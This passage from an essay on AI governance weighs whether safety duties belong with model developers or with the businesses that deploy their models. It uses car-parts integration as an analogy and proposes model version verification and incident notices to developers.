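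The method also needs a competent integrator. A carmaker employs safety engineers and is responsible for the finished vehicle. Some companies that build on AI models are comparable, such as a bank with a department for testing its models, but the language app might have two founders and no clinician. When the recruiter pastes CVs into a chat window, there is no integrator, because the recruiter chose the new use and has never seen a list of assumptions.

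Finally, the part has to stay the same after the integrator has checked it. Chip makers announce changes to their products, but Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases of its model over nineteen months. Developers can also change a model's instructions, filters or tools without changing its name. All nine developers in the comparison offered dated or numbered versions, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model described in its safety report.

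This last shortcoming is the easiest to fix. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each version of a model by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can confirm that nothing has changed. Abraham and Bucknall propose new safety tests after a large change in ability, new documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and a public log of any change to components such as filters or instructions. An app's makers would then know when to repeat their tests, though even a fixed version would not be predictable in the way a chip is, because small changes in wording can produce different replies.

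### Upstream or downstream?

One argument for placing most duties upstream, on the model's developer, is that a single correction there reaches every app that uses the model. The developer can also see patterns that no customer can. At the rate that Sharma and colleagues found for severely distorted beliefs, an app with 1,000 conversations a month would have about nine cases a year, and its makers would have to read 12,000 conversations to find them. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises research recommending that regulators begin with upstream obligations and voluntary guidance before regulating downstream developers directly, even though those developers are an essential part of the chain.

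The case for downstream duties starts from Narayanan and Kapoor's point that safety depends on context. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which cites a similar argument by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, concludes that many safety-critical settings may be better off with simpler, purpose-built systems than with general-purpose AI. Only someone downstream can choose between the two. The agency also knows which applicants it rejected, and the developer can't learn this from requests, however many it sees.

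Privacy is another reason not to give the developer all the responsibility. A developer with a duty to discover every harmful use would have to examine people's confidential conversations with a doctor's or a lawyer's software. *Beyond Training* observes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run, and that the law on such monitoring lags behind the technology.

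Companies that rent out computing power could help oversee how AI is used after release by keeping records, verifying claims and cutting off customers who break the rules. But *Beyond Training* warns that rules aimed only at the largest of these companies would miss open-weight models that people run elsewhere.

The car industry's division of labour suggests that sharing responsibility is better than assigning it all to one side. The maker of a part is responsible for the part and its stated assumptions, and the integrator is responsible for checking those assumptions. For AI, the developer should be responsible for faults that appear across many uses, for telling customers when the model changes, and for stating its assumptions in plain language. The deployer should be responsible for the setting and for what happens to people in it. Where the deployer is one recruiter or a firm of two,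 the developer must take on more of the burden, because people aren't protected if the deployer lacks the skill to carry out its duties.

A developer that releases open weights can do little about how they are used afterwards, so its duties have to be heavier before release. After that, only the people who run the copies, or those who rent them the computers, can correct a harmful use.

For models that a developer still controls, the easiest improvement is to require app makers to tell the developer what their app is for and what has gone wrong with it. Article 25 of the AI Act makes suppliers help the providers of high-risk systems, but the makers of an ordinary app have no matching duty to the developer. A short notice at launch and another after any serious incident would be enough. The developer in the invented case could have used the launch notice to test its model on hesitant Spanish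 before many learners had used the app. Its ten days to report a death would also begin soon after the app's makers learned of it, because they would have to send the incident notice.
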